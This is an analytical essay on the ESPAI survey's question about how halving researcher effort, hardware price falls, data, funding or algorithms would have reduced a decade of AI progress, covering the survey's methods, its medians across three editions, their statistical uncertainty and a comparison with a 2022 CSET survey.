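# What AI researchers say drives AI progress: the input-halving question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

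## What the survey asks, and of whom

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its input-halving question has five items, each about one input to AI progress: researcher effort, the fall in the price of computing hardware, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. In each item, respondents imagine that the past decade had seen about half as much of that input, and they estimate how much less AI progress would have followed.

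Anyone who forecasts AI or tries to steer it needs some view of which of these matters most. If cheap hardware drove most of the progress, the future pace depends heavily on chip prices and on how much compute (the computation used to train, run and experiment with AI systems) developers can afford, and a limit on chips would slow the field a lot. If researchers and their ideas drove most of it, a limit on chips would have less effect, and AI systems that could do research themselves might speed up progress without new hardware. A shortage of data or money could also hold the field back. Nobody can rerun the decade with half the researchers. Asking the people who did the research is easier, but it gives only their opinions, at the time of the survey, about something that never happened.

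### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times. It asked researchers the input-halving question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth edition, from 2024.

For each survey, the team wrote individually to people who had recently published at major machine learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 round, in which the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 responded, or 21%. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people from the same two conferences and got 738 responses, some of them partial, for a rate of 17%. For the 2023 survey, the team added three more conferences and a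 journal, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may have been unusual. Grace addresses this concern in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few people can have left because they disliked a question. Those who never started could still differ from those who did, but the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 and sent repeated reminders. Grace thinks the response rate is ordinary for such a large mailing. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but suggests a rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

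She acknowledges that researchers who work on AI safety were probably more eager than others to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that as a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of respondents. She also acknowledges that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate, and that AI Impacts could do more to measure it, for example by paying some people much more than $50.

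Most of this defends the survey's best-known result, the median 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad, and for that purpose it is fairly convincing. It bears less directly on the input items, because alarm about AI has no obvious link to whether someone credits hardware or researchers with the progress of the past decade. Where someone works might affect that judgement, though. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared samples of respondents and non-respondents from the 2023 survey. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the base rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Industry researchers are the most likely to have seen at first hand what a very large compute budget does, so their views on hardware could plausibly differ from those of academics who never had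 one. The team checked whether such traits went with different forecasts about human-level AI, but that doesn't help us guess how a shortage of industry respondents would skew answers to the input items.

Respondents' experience is a further limit. The question covers ten years, but the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, and the median career length in 2016 was six. A typical respondent therefore knows part of the decade mainly from reading about it.

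To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, and in 2016 each person who reached this part got a random three of the five items. Each item got between 59 and 71 answers, which implies that roughly 110 of the 352 respondents saw at least one. Random allocation keeps these small groups representative of the respondents as a whole, apart from noise. But the groups who judged hardware and algorithms, for example, only partly overlapped, so a gap of a few points between two items could easily come from differences in who answered them.

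### The five items

The items come about halfway through the questionnaire. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they follow questions about when machines will outperform human workers and whether AI that does research could set off a runaway acceleration. A short introduction describes them as questions about how sensitive progress in AI capabilities is to changes in inputs. The table paraphrases AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

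| Item | What respondents imagine | Illustration in the item | Example answers in the item (% less progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much effort went into AI research over the past decade | 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000 | 50 or 20 |
| Hardware price | The cost of computing hardware fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | Around half as far on a log scale | 75 or 20 |
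| Training data | Half as much effort went into making datasets larger and more available | Half as many datasets, or substantially smaller or poorer ones | 20 |
| Funding | Academic and industry labs had half as much money | An average lab budget of $10 million a year instead of $20 million | 20 |
| Algorithms | AI algorithms made half as much progress | Conceptual insights half as frequent | 20 |

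How sensitive progress is to an input is a narrower question than how much credit the input deserves. A field may owe nearly everything to some input and still lose little from having half as much of it, if the other half mostly went to duplicated work. A respondent who gives a low number for researchers is saying that the field could have managed with fewer, not that researchers are unimportant.

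AI Impacts deliberately left "progress in AI capabilities" undefined. It told respondents that the concept is imprecise and that they should think of progress "as you naturally conceive of it". A single measure would have been hard to find, since the respondents worked on everything from translation to robotics. But without one, a percentage of progress has no fixed unit, and two respondents can both answer 50 and mean different things. Suppose the best system's score on some test rose from 50% to 90% over the decade. A respondent who thinks in points takes "50% less progress" to mean a gain of 20 points instead of 40, and so a score of 70%. A respondent who thinks in error rates sees errors falling fivefold, from 50% to 10%, and might halve that fall on a log scale, which leaves an error rate of about 22% and a score of about 78%.

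The researcher item is the least ambiguous of the five. Because it includes the words "of the same quality", respondents can't assume that only the weaker half of the field disappears. They still have to decide how many of the missing researchers' ideas someone else would have had anyway, but that judgment is central to the question.

The data item is a little less precise, because it halves the effort that people put into datasets while its illustrations describe the datasets themselves. Half the effort need not mean half the data, since much training text and imagery comes from people who put it online for their own reasons.

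For hardware, respondents imagine that the price of computation fell about half as far on a log scale, not that labs had half as much compute or spent half as much on it. The imagined price matches the real one at the start of the period, but by the end a dollar buys a quarter of the computation it really bought. Grace and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that this item is an exception to the halving. The price also doesn't determine how much computation labs would have used. They could have spent more on the more expensive chips or worked harder on efficient code, and respondents had no instruction on whether to allow for that.

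The algorithm item halves something that the other inputs produce. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which achieve more with the same compute and data. It comes from researchers, who need computers to test their ideas, and from the money that pays for both. A respondent can therefore consistently answer 20 for researchers and 50 for algorithms, because losing half the researchers might reduce the field's insights by much less than half, while the algorithm item assumes that half the insights are gone. The item is also very close to what respondents are estimating. For anyone who thinks of AI progress as better algorithms, halving algorithmic progress halves AI progress more or less by definition.

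Funding overlaps with almost everything else on the list, because labs spend it on researchers, hardware and data. If halving funding meant half as much staff, hardware and data work, the loss of progress should be at least as large as from halving the staff alone. A respondent might estimate a smaller loss if they expect labs to cut their least useful projects first, or salaries to be lower in a field with less money. The question does not specify which of these adjustments to include.

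Given these overlaps, the five answers are not shares of a whole and need not sum to 100. The inputs may also be complementary, so that losing part of one wastes part of the others. A lab with twenty researchers but computers for only ten gets little from the other ten researchers. Someone who thought progress was proportional to each input, with the rest held fixed, would answer 50 for four of the items and 75 for hardware, which is a coherent set of answers even though it sums to 275.

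### Printed examples and later changes

The 50 for researchers and the 75 for hardware in that calculation are AI Impacts' examples. The researcher item gives 50 as the answer for someone who thinks progress is linear in the number of researchers. The hardware item gives 75 for someone who thinks progress is linear in 1/cost, since 1 − 5/20 = 75%. Both items also give 20 as an alternative, and the other three items give only 20.

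People who are unsure of a number tend to drift toward one they have just read, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If that happened here, it would have pushed hardware answers up relative to the others, and the data, funding and algorithm answers down toward 20. The 2016 and 2022 questionnaires contain only one version of each item, so there is no way to tell from the answers how strong the effect was. This seems like a real weakness, because AI Impacts has found that wording matters a great deal elsewhere in the survey. In 2023 it asked in two logically equivalent ways when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. Grace and colleagues report that the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other. AI Impacts averages over such pairs for its forecasting questions, but it can't do that for the input items.

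AI Impacts tests its questions beforehand by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think it means. Some confusion about the input items probably remained. In 2023 the team saw many more answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% than it expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The wording has hardly changed since 2016, so the editions are comparable in form. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of both earlier rounds. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats four of the five input items unchanged, including the reference to a lab with $20 million a year. The exception is the hardware item, which began "Over the last 10 years" in 2016 but begins "Over the last n years" in 2022, with a literal "n" instead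 of a number. Grace and colleagues quote the same phrase for 2023 and explain that they kept it to match previous surveys, though it matches only the 2022 one.

The designers may have come to doubt that a twentyfold fall in prices had taken exactly ten years. Respondents now had to supply the period themselves or ignore it. If hardware prices had been falling more slowly than the 2016 item implied, a twentyfold fall took more than a decade, and the hardware item covers a longer period than the other four. Hardware is therefore somewhat harder to compare with the other inputs in 2022 and 2023 than it was in 2016.

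The other four items still refer to "the past decade", which began in about 2006 for the 2016 respondents and about 2013 for the 2023 respondents. The field had changed substantially between those dates. If the answers differ between editions, researchers may have changed their minds about what drives AI progress, or they may be describing different years.

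## What researchers answered in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In all three years, respondents expected a slower fall in hardware prices to cause the biggest loss of progress, though in 2016 the algorithm item tied with it. They expected halving researcher effort to cause one of the smallest losses. AI Impacts published the median answer to each item for 2016 and 2022, but the number of people who answered each item only for 2016. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 answers in a chart and state which items came highest and lowest, so the last column of the table ranks the items.

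| Item | 2016 median, % less progress (answers) | 2022 median, % less progress | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30 (71) | 25 | One of the two lowest |
| Hardware price | 50 (64) | 60 | Highest |
| Training data | 40 (71) | 50 | In between |
| Funding | 40 (68) | 35 | In between |
| Algorithms | 50 (59) | 50 | One of the two lowest |

The average of the five medians hardly changed, from 42 in 2016 to 44 in 2022. Respondents typically thought that losing about half of any one input would have reduced the decade's progress by a quarter to a half, or a little more for hardware.

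The printed example of 20 may have lowered the answers on data, funding and algorithms, but every median for those items was still 35 or more. The hardware medians were between the two examples given for that item.

In 2016 and 2022, respondents thought that halving the field's insights would reduce progress by around twice as much as halving the number of researchers. These two estimates are consistent if many researchers pursue the same ideas.

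### How much a few points mean

A median from about 65 people is imprecise. If the answers to an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 × 25/√65, or 3.9 points, and a 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The 2016 median of 40 for funding would then be consistent with a median of about 33 to 47 among all the researchers the survey was meant to represent.

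The 25 points are an assumption, and the real uncertainty could be larger. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, fewer of them would lie near the middle, and the median would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. Another method makes no assumption about how the answers are distributed. If 65 answers are sorted in order, the 95% interval for the median runs from the 25th answer to the 41st. People tend to give round numbers, so those two answers could easily be 30 and 50.

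Comparing two items is harder still, because both medians contain error. With a standard deviation of 25, the difference between two medians is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the 2016 answers can't establish that respondents thought hardware (50) mattered more than data or funding (both 40).

If all five true medians were the same, chance alone would still separate the highest and lowest sample medians by about 9 points on average, and by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. The gap in 2016 was 20 points, with researcher effort lowest and hardware and algorithms highest, so the difference is probably real. It isn't certain from 2016 alone, because if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, one time in twenty chance would produce a gap of more than about 24 points, rather than 15. But the 2022 respondents also put researcher effort last, 35 points below hardware, which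 makes luck a much less likely explanation.

Funding came out above researcher effort by a smaller gap, 10 points, in both years. Either gap could be noise, but it's less likely that both are. The ordering also makes sense, because labs spend money on things besides staff.

These calculations treat the people who answered each item as separate groups, but in 2016 about half of those who answered one item also answered any given other one. If people who give high numbers on one item tend to give them on others, comparisons between items are slightly more precise than calculated above. AI Impacts charted these correlations for 2016, but each person saw three items, so only about 33 people answered any given pair. With 33 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be distinguishable from zero, so only fairly strong correlations can be detected in the chart.

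### Changes between 2016 and 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the medians for hardware and data rose by 10 points, those for researcher effort and funding fell by 5, and the median for algorithms stayed at 50. These shifts may reflect a real change in opinion. By 2022, respondents had watched labs train much larger models on much larger datasets, and might reasonably have given more weight to hardware and data.

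The numbers only weakly support that story. The strength of the support depends on how many people answered in 2022, which can be roughly estimated from a neighbouring question. Grace and colleagues report that a question about whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is correct got 232 answers in 2016 and 386 in 2022. If answers to the input items grew in the same proportion, each item had about 110 in 2022. A change between the two years would then be uncertain by about 10 points either way, again using a standard deviation of 25. The 5-point falls are well within that range, and the 10-point rises are at its edge.

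The gap between hardware and researcher effort widened from 20 points to 35. On the same assumptions, this 15-point change has a margin of error of about 13 points, but picking out the largest gap after seeing the results overstates how surprising it is. The missing time period in the 2022 hardware item may also have contributed to the widening.

Even a real change in the medians would not show that individual researchers had changed their minds, because most of the 738 people who responded in 2022 can't have been among the 352 who responded in 2016. AI Impacts gave people who had taken an earlier survey the same questions again, to compare their answers over time. Such a comparison would be better evidence of changed minds than the medians in the table.

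### The algorithm item in 2023

The order changed most between 2022 and 2023. Algorithms tied for first place in 2016 and for second in 2022, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues place them with researcher effort as the inputs whose halving would have least affected AI progress.

This doesn't show much about how far the answers moved. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 answers as relatively even across inputs, so the middle and bottom of the order may be only a few points apart. The algorithm answers could even have stayed around 50 while the answers for other inputs rose. Grace and colleagues identify the two inputs with the least effect in the January 2024 preprint but not in the October 2025 journal version, where they still report that hardware had the greatest effect and that respondents saw every input as contributing substantially.

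The 2023 order is not necessarily much more precise than the 2022 order. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, but the team split them across more questions. The question about the intelligence explosion argument, for example, got 299 answers in 2023, fewer than in 2022.

If the drop is real, the venues added in 2023 could have caused it, but this seems fairly unlikely. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not, and the two groups' forecasts for most individual AI tasks differed by less than a year. Their forecasts of when machines could outperform humans at every task differed by about three months. However, the comparison covers only forecasts, and the groups' views about what caused past progress could differ more.

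Another possibility is that events changed people's minds. The 2022 survey closed in August, before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey opened in October, after the release of GPT-4. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers who had watched familiar methods do much better at larger scale might well conclude that new algorithms had mattered less than they had thought.

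But the median answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion were the same in 2022 and 2023. For example, the median respondent in both years gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task. If 2023 had changed how researchers think about the sources of AI progress, one might expect these answers to change too. This counts only slightly against the explanation, because respondents could revise their view of the past without changing their forecast.

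### Spread, and the answers of 0% and 100%

The researchers disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In the 2023 chart, each item has a box covering the middle half of the answers and lines extending to the more extreme ones. Grace and colleagues describe "a wide range of views about each input" and take this to imply a large degree of uncertainty.

Some of the spread probably comes less from uncertainty about causes than from respondents working in different areas of AI, since cheap hardware may have mattered far more in one area than in another. The lack of a common measure of progress probably adds to the spread too.

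Some of this may also come from respondents misunderstanding the question, which the team suspected was behind the surplus of 0% and 100% answers. The surplus appeared for every input. An answer of 0% means that halving the input would have made no difference, which someone could sincerely believe about work on datasets in a mostly theoretical area. A sincere answer of 100% is harder to understand, because it means that with half the funding, or half the researchers, the field would have made no progress in ten years.

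Respondents could answer 100% by mistake in several ways. One might think the question asks how much progress would have remained, and write 100 to say that the input made no difference. Another might imagine the input disappearing entirely, and write 100 for anything the field could not do without. The same answer could therefore reflect opposite views of how much an input matters.

The research team had no way to filter such answers out, so any that were given are still in the results. In the forecasting questions, it could detect some confused answers, because the chance that something has happened cannot fall as the years pass. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people for this reason in 2023, about one in thirteen of the people who answered forecasting questions. But an input item asks for a single percentage, and any number from 0 to 100 is a valid answer. Nobody gave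 an invalid answer to the input items in 2023, so they excluded none.

The effect of mistaken answers depends on their values. Suppose 10 of 65 answers to an item are mistakes. If five are 0 and five are 100, they leave the median unchanged but make opinion look more divided than it is. If all ten are 100 and the other 55 answers average 40, the mean rises from 40 to 49. The median moves from the 28th of those 55 answers to the 33rd, which could raise it by several points or not at all. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction on one or two items could therefore change the order of inputs that are close together.

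One check would be to drop the 0s and 100s and see whether hardware still comes first. This would discard some sincere answers, but if the ranking stayed the same, it would be more credible. AI Impacts has published the individual 2023 answers, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them.

### The conclusion about cheap computing

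In the preprint, Grace and colleagues argue that the relatively even answers from 2023 count against "a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. This is compatible with hardware coming first by a modest margin. But their argument assumes that these percentages show the relative importance of the inputs, even though the hardware item involves a different kind of hypothetical change from the other four.

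The journal version omits this conclusion but keeps the finding that hardware had the greatest effect. In the 2016 survey, algorithms and hardware tied at 50, which fits the conclusion well. In the 2022 survey, hardware alone ranked highest and the medians ranged from 25 to 60, which is harder to describe as even.

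## What the answers imply when turned into numbers

A median answer such as "30% less progress" describes only the effect of halving an input. To use it in a forecast, you need a rule that covers other changes. You could use an elasticity, which treats progress as a power of the input, or the additive model, which assumes that each input contributed a separate share of progress and that the shares sum to 100%. AI Impacts published the answers as percentages and did not make the conversions below.

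### Elasticities

The elasticity is the exponent e in the rule that multiplying an input by r multiplies progress by r^e. In 2016 the median respondent thought that halving researcher effort would have reduced the decade's progress by 30%, to 0.7 of what it was. So 0.7 = 0.5^e, and e = ln 0.7 / ln 0.5, or about 0.51. The 2022 median of 25% gives 0.42. For funding, the reductions of 40% in 2016 and 35% in 2022 give 0.74 and 0.62.

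An exponent of 1 would mean that progress is proportional to the input. With an exponent of 0.51, twice as many researchers would make 43% more progress, and a second halving would reduce the remaining progress by another 30%. The answers can't confirm either prediction because respondents judged only one change to each input, which is enough to calculate an exponent but not to check whether it applies to other changes. A respondent could think, for example, that the field would have coped with half its researchers but collapsed with a tenth of them.

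For hardware, respondents imagined a larger change, in which compute per dollar ends the period at a quarter of its actual level. With the 2016 answer, 0.5 = 0.25^e, so e is 0.50. With the 2022 answer, e is 0.66.

| Item | Exponent, 2016 | Exponent, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Hardware price | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Training data | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Funding | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Algorithms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

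Hardware no longer ranks first when the answers are converted this way. With these exponents, halving compute per dollar would have reduced progress by 29% according to the 2016 respondents, about the same as halving the number of researchers, and by 37% according to the 2022 respondents. But compute per dollar would have been a quarter of its actual level only at the end of the period. If prices fell steadily and labs spent the same amount every year, they would have bought 39% as much compute over the whole period as they did. That raises the hardware exponents to 0.74 and 0.98, close to those for data. So hardware's lead in the survey depends partly on the size of the change that respondents imagined.

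All these exponents are imprecise. If the 2016 median for researchers is uncertain by 8 points either way, its exponent could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.69, so the apparent fall to 0.42 in 2022 is little evidence of a real change.

### Why half the researchers might cost less than half the progress

Duplicated work is one reason for an exponent below 1. Suppose the field were split into two equal halves that worked independently, and each half found two-thirds of the ideas within reach. Together they would miss one idea in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and find eight-ninths. Removing one half would reduce this to six-ninths, a loss of 25%, which matches the 2022 median. Both halves would find four-ninths of the ideas, which is half of what the whole field finds. That is a lot of duplication, but it isn't absurd over ten years, since a group that publishes first may be only a year or two ahead of the next.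 But researchers read each other's papers and avoid repeating them, so duplication probably isn't the whole explanation.

Returns can also diminish without any duplication if researchers start with the most promising projects. A respondent who thinks the weaker half of all projects produced 30% of progress would answer 30 if a smaller field would have kept the stronger half. If a random half of the projects had disappeared, the same respondent should answer 50. The item specifies that the missing researchers are as good as the rest, but not which projects would go with them. An exponent of 0.51 may therefore describe a smaller field that kept its most productive projects. If so, it would understate the damage from an event that removed researchers regardless of their projects.

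### Shares that exceed 100%

The additive model fits the common question of how much AI progress came from hardware and how much from software. It makes most sense with progress measured on a log scale, because improvements that multiply each other add up on that scale.

A price fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 removes 1 − ln 5/ln 20, or 46.3%, of the fall on a log scale. If losing 46.3% of the fall reduces progress by 50%, as the 2016 answer implies, the whole fall contributed 50/0.463, or 108%, of progress. The 2022 answer of 60% gives 130%. For algorithms, the median respondent in both years thought that halving the improvement would reduce progress by 50%, so the whole improvement contributed 100%. Hardware and algorithms together come to 208% in 2016 and 230% in 2022, and data would add another 80% or 100%. Because these totals exceed 100%, either the additive model or the answers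 are wrong.

The problem also appears in individual answers, so it doesn't come from adding up medians from different groups of people. Under the additive model, nobody should answer more than 46 to the hardware item, because even if hardware produced all the progress, the change described would remove only 46% of it. About half of the respondents answered 50 or more in 2016, and about half answered 60 or more in 2022. Some may have rounded 46 up to 50, since the item describes the change as "around half as far on a log scale", but rounding can't explain answers of 60 or more.

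The individual 2023 answers that AI Impacts has released allow a further test. If a respondent saw both items and held an additive view, their answers on hardware and algorithms should sum to at most 50. Someone could pass this test and still be wrong about AI. A survey about AI use by the evaluation organisation METR (2026) had the same limitation. It compared several measures of how much AI adds to people's work, but METR had "little means to test whether perceptions match reality".

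### Complementary inputs

The most natural explanation is probably that progress requires both hardware and algorithms. In the forum thread *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, which is about how to divide AI research between computers and people, one commenter suggests a standard economic formula, G = X^a × Y^b, where output G is the product of powers of two inputs. When inputs multiply like this, the losses from removing each one can sum to far more than 100%.

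The formula gives sensible results for the 2016 medians. If cheaper hardware multiplied AI capabilities by 4.5 over the decade and better algorithms multiplied them by 4, capabilities grew 18-fold. With the smaller price fall, hardware's factor would have been about 2.2, and with half the algorithmic progress on a log scale, the algorithms' factor would have been 2. Either change alone would have left capabilities at half their actual level, so a respondent who pictured this would answer 50 to both items. On a log scale, hardware accounts for 52% of the progress and algorithms for 48%. The 2022 medians fit factors of 7.2 for hardware and 4 for algorithms, which give shares of 59% and 41%.

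This works only if respondents compared final levels of capability. Someone who pictured the same decade but measured progress on a log scale would answer 24 to both items. The answers therefore depend as much on how respondents measured progress as on what they believe causes it.

Hardware may also have helped to produce the algorithms. According to another commenter, researchers once believed that very deep neural networks were impossible to train. Faster computers let them experiment, and they found a way to set a network's initial weights that also speeds up training on slow machines. In principle, someone could have discovered it in the 1990s. This is one anecdote from a forum, but the mechanism is plausible. If the account is right, a slower fall in hardware prices would have delayed some algorithmic progress, and respondents could reasonably count that progress under both items.

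### Cost ratios, printed examples and answers of 50

Respondents may have ignored the log scale and thought in raw cost ratios. Compute per dollar ends up 75% lower, so dividing the loss of progress by 75% gives hardware a share of 67% for a 50% loss and 80% for a 60% loss. The hardware item encourages this reading because its printed example of 75 comes from the same calculation. But with algorithms at 100%, the total is still 167% or 180%, so raw ratios would explain only part of the excess over 100%.

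The printed examples explain less of it. The only example in the algorithm item is 20, which would have lowered the answers, so correcting for it would push the algorithms' share above 100%. The example of 75 in the hardware item could have raised the answers, but if algorithms produced all the progress, the correct answer for hardware would be 0, and the example would have had to raise the median from 0 to 50 or 60.

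The examples are a bigger problem for comparing hardware with researchers. The midpoint of the two printed examples is 47.5 for hardware and 35 for researchers. If respondents had all chosen the midpoint, the two medians would have differed by 12.5 points, compared with the actual gap of 20 points in 2016. The examples didn't change, so they can't explain why the gap grew to 35 points in 2022.

Some evidence suggests that including examples in a question can change the answers greatly. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think something similar might affect AI researchers, though the researchers' quantitative training might reduce the effect.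 The input items concern percentages far from zero, so answers have much less room to move.

People also tend to answer 50 when they have no idea, and every item except hardware describes something as half its actual size, which makes 50 even more tempting. Four of the ten medians from 2016 and 2022 are exactly 50. If 40% of respondents gave 50 by default, the median would be 50 even if four-fifths of the others had answered less. Default answers could therefore explain the medians for algorithms, and for hardware in 2016, even if respondents didn't believe the inputs were complementary. They can't explain the median of 60 for hardware in 2022. A spike at 50 wouldn't prove that people were guessing, because 50 is also the sincere answer of anyone who thinks progress is proportional to the input.

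### What happens to the other inputs

The items don't specify whether the other inputs stay fixed, and the exponents depend heavily on this. For hardware, the exponent of 0.50 assumes that labs would have spent the same amount on compute. If a respondent expected labs to spend twice as much by the end of the period, the labs would have had half the actual compute instead of a quarter. The same 50% loss then gives an exponent of 1, so the same answer is consistent with either steeply diminishing returns to compute or no diminishing returns.

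If the number of researchers had been halved but budgets and computers had stayed the same, each remaining researcher would have had twice as much money and computing power, which would have softened the loss. If the number of computers had also been halved, the loss would probably have been larger.

The funding answers offer a rough check, if we assume that half the money buys half the researchers and half the compute, and that the effects multiply. Using the 2016 exponents, halving researchers leaves 0.7 of progress and halving compute leaves 0.71 of that, so halving funding should reduce progress by about 50%. The median answer was 40%. In 2022 the same calculation gives 53%, and the median was 35%. Including data would widen both gaps. The 2016 gap could easily be noise, but the 2022 gap is harder to dismiss. Respondents may have expected labs to absorb much of a funding cut, or they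 may have judged each item without thinking about the others. In the second case, a single model of AI progress built from their answers would be more coherent than their opinions were.

### Whether similar answers show that no input dominates

The multiplicative model gives some support to Grace and colleagues' argument that the similar answers across inputs in 2023 are evidence against cheap computing as the dominant driver. If hardware had produced 90% of progress on a log scale, a respondent who answered 50 for hardware should have answered only about 8 for algorithms. The median answer for algorithms was near 50, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that algorithms barely mattered.

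But similar answers across inputs are weak evidence against a more moderate kind of dominance. In the same model, if the 2022 median were 8 points higher for hardware and 8 points lower for algorithms, hardware's share would rise from 59% to 69%. If some respondents were confused or answered 50 by default, the answers would also be more alike than respondents' real views. And if inputs were useful only in fixed proportions, halving any of them would halve progress, so every answer would be 50 and it would be unclear what it meant for one input to dominate.

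The comparison also mixes two kinds of change, because the hardware and algorithm items reduce an improvement while the researcher and funding items halve an amount. A constant number of researchers still makes progress, but constant hardware prices add no further gains. Hardware and algorithms are therefore the fairest pair to compare, although the hardware item covers only the fall in prices. Someone who thinks AI advanced mainly because labs spent far more on compute could still give a modest answer for hardware.

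The finding about researchers is more reliable. One of the two printed examples would have pushed the answers up, as would any habit of answering 50, yet the median was 30 in 2016 and 25 in 2022. Respondents in those years apparently expected diminishing returns to the number of researchers. But many of them may have assumed that the remaining researchers would keep all the money and computers, so it doesn't follow that they thought halving the field in every respect would have reduced progress by only a quarter.

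## How the answers bear on the dispute over hardware and software

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress depends mainly on more and cheaper compute or on better algorithms. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes a framework in which AI capabilities rise with both training compute and work on better algorithms. A slide deck on the same subject, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, combines the two into "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A lab that doubles its compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient has four times as much effective compute. Forecasters can still disagree about how much each factor contributed to past growth, and about whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

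The dispute also matters for policy. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* describes compute as scarce, concentrated and controllable, like oil and steel, but acknowledges that others see it as one input among many, about as important as talent or data. The ESPAI answers might seem to favour the second view, since respondents expected substantially less progress if any of the five inputs were halved.

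### Who has used the answers

Few people seem to have used the answers as evidence in this dispute. The clearest case is the 2023 survey team, Grace and colleagues, who used them to argue against the view that cheap computing dominates. But they later moved the result from the main text of the preprint to an appendix of the journal version. Grace (2017) left the input items off her list of the most interesting findings from 2016 in *Some survey results!*, though much of the data had not yet been released. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) mention the 2022 items as related work in *Resource Democratization* and expect the final results to be informative, but draw no conclusion from them.

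Other arguments about hardware use researchers' opinions more loosely. Bayesian Investor (2017), a blog post, draws on Geoffrey Hinton's list of what had held neural networks back: labelled datasets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, poorly set initial weights, and the wrong non-linearity (the function each unit applies to its input). The blogger counts the slow computers as clear evidence for the importance of hardware. The blogger treats the non-linearity as weaker evidence, because researchers still find it hard to explain why the better function works, which suggests they found it by testing many options. The better way of setting initial weights is mild evidence against the importance of hardware, since it looks more like a theoretical insight.

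The blogger also suspects that leading researchers overstate their own contribution and so understate the importance of hardware. That bias could affect the ESPAI answers too, but respondents rated researcher effort near the bottom in all three years, which you wouldn't expect from people who wanted credit for their field.

A more basic reason for the lack of use may be that the answers don't supply the inputs a forecasting model requires. A model of effective compute requires an estimate of how much faster algorithms improve when labs add researchers or computers. The ESPAI answers are percentages of "progress", which the survey doesn't define, and the questions don't specify what happens to the other inputs.

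### The Georgetown survey

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, around the same time as that year's ESPAI. Gelles and colleagues report that the team compiled email addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences. It added 3,894 people in technical AI jobs, found through LinkedIn data. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

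If CSET invited everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% responded, compared with 17% for the 2022 ESPAI, so there is more reason to worry that CSET's respondents were unrepresentative. CSET also collected 47 responses through its networks and found that including them didn't change the core results. That is a little reassuring, but people who respond through a network may be unrepresentative too.

In one question, CSET asked about nearly the same five inputs as the ESPAI. Respondents said how far they agreed that each input had driven AI progress over the past decade and would drive it over the next. They rated each input separately and didn't have to choose the most important.

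| Factor | Past decade, % who strongly agreed | Next decade, % who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59 | 40 |
| More or better data | 47 | 44 |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33 | 42 |
| More researchers in the field | 32 | 35 |
| Better algorithms | 31 | 53 |

In the CSET survey, compute came first and data second as drivers of the past decade's AI progress, and the other three factors were too close to rank with about 400 respondents. The order in the 2022 ESPAI was similar, except that algorithms tied for second. The two surveys ran in the same summer, so events can't explain the difference, but the wording might. The ESPAI asks respondents to suppose that half of all algorithmic progress is missing, which removes a lot of AI progress almost by definition, while CSET asks only whether better algorithms were responsible for the progress that happened.

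The CSET result also makes the low ranking of algorithms in the 2023 ESPAI a little less surprising, because at least one group of researchers already gave algorithms less credit than compute before ChatGPT was released.

CSET's respondents expected the next decade to be different. Strong agreement fell by 19 points for compute and rose by 22 for algorithms, the only two statistically significant changes. Using either survey's answers about the past to predict the future would therefore mean assuming that the drivers of progress will stay the same, which CSET's respondents didn't expect.

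### What limits a researcher and what limits the field

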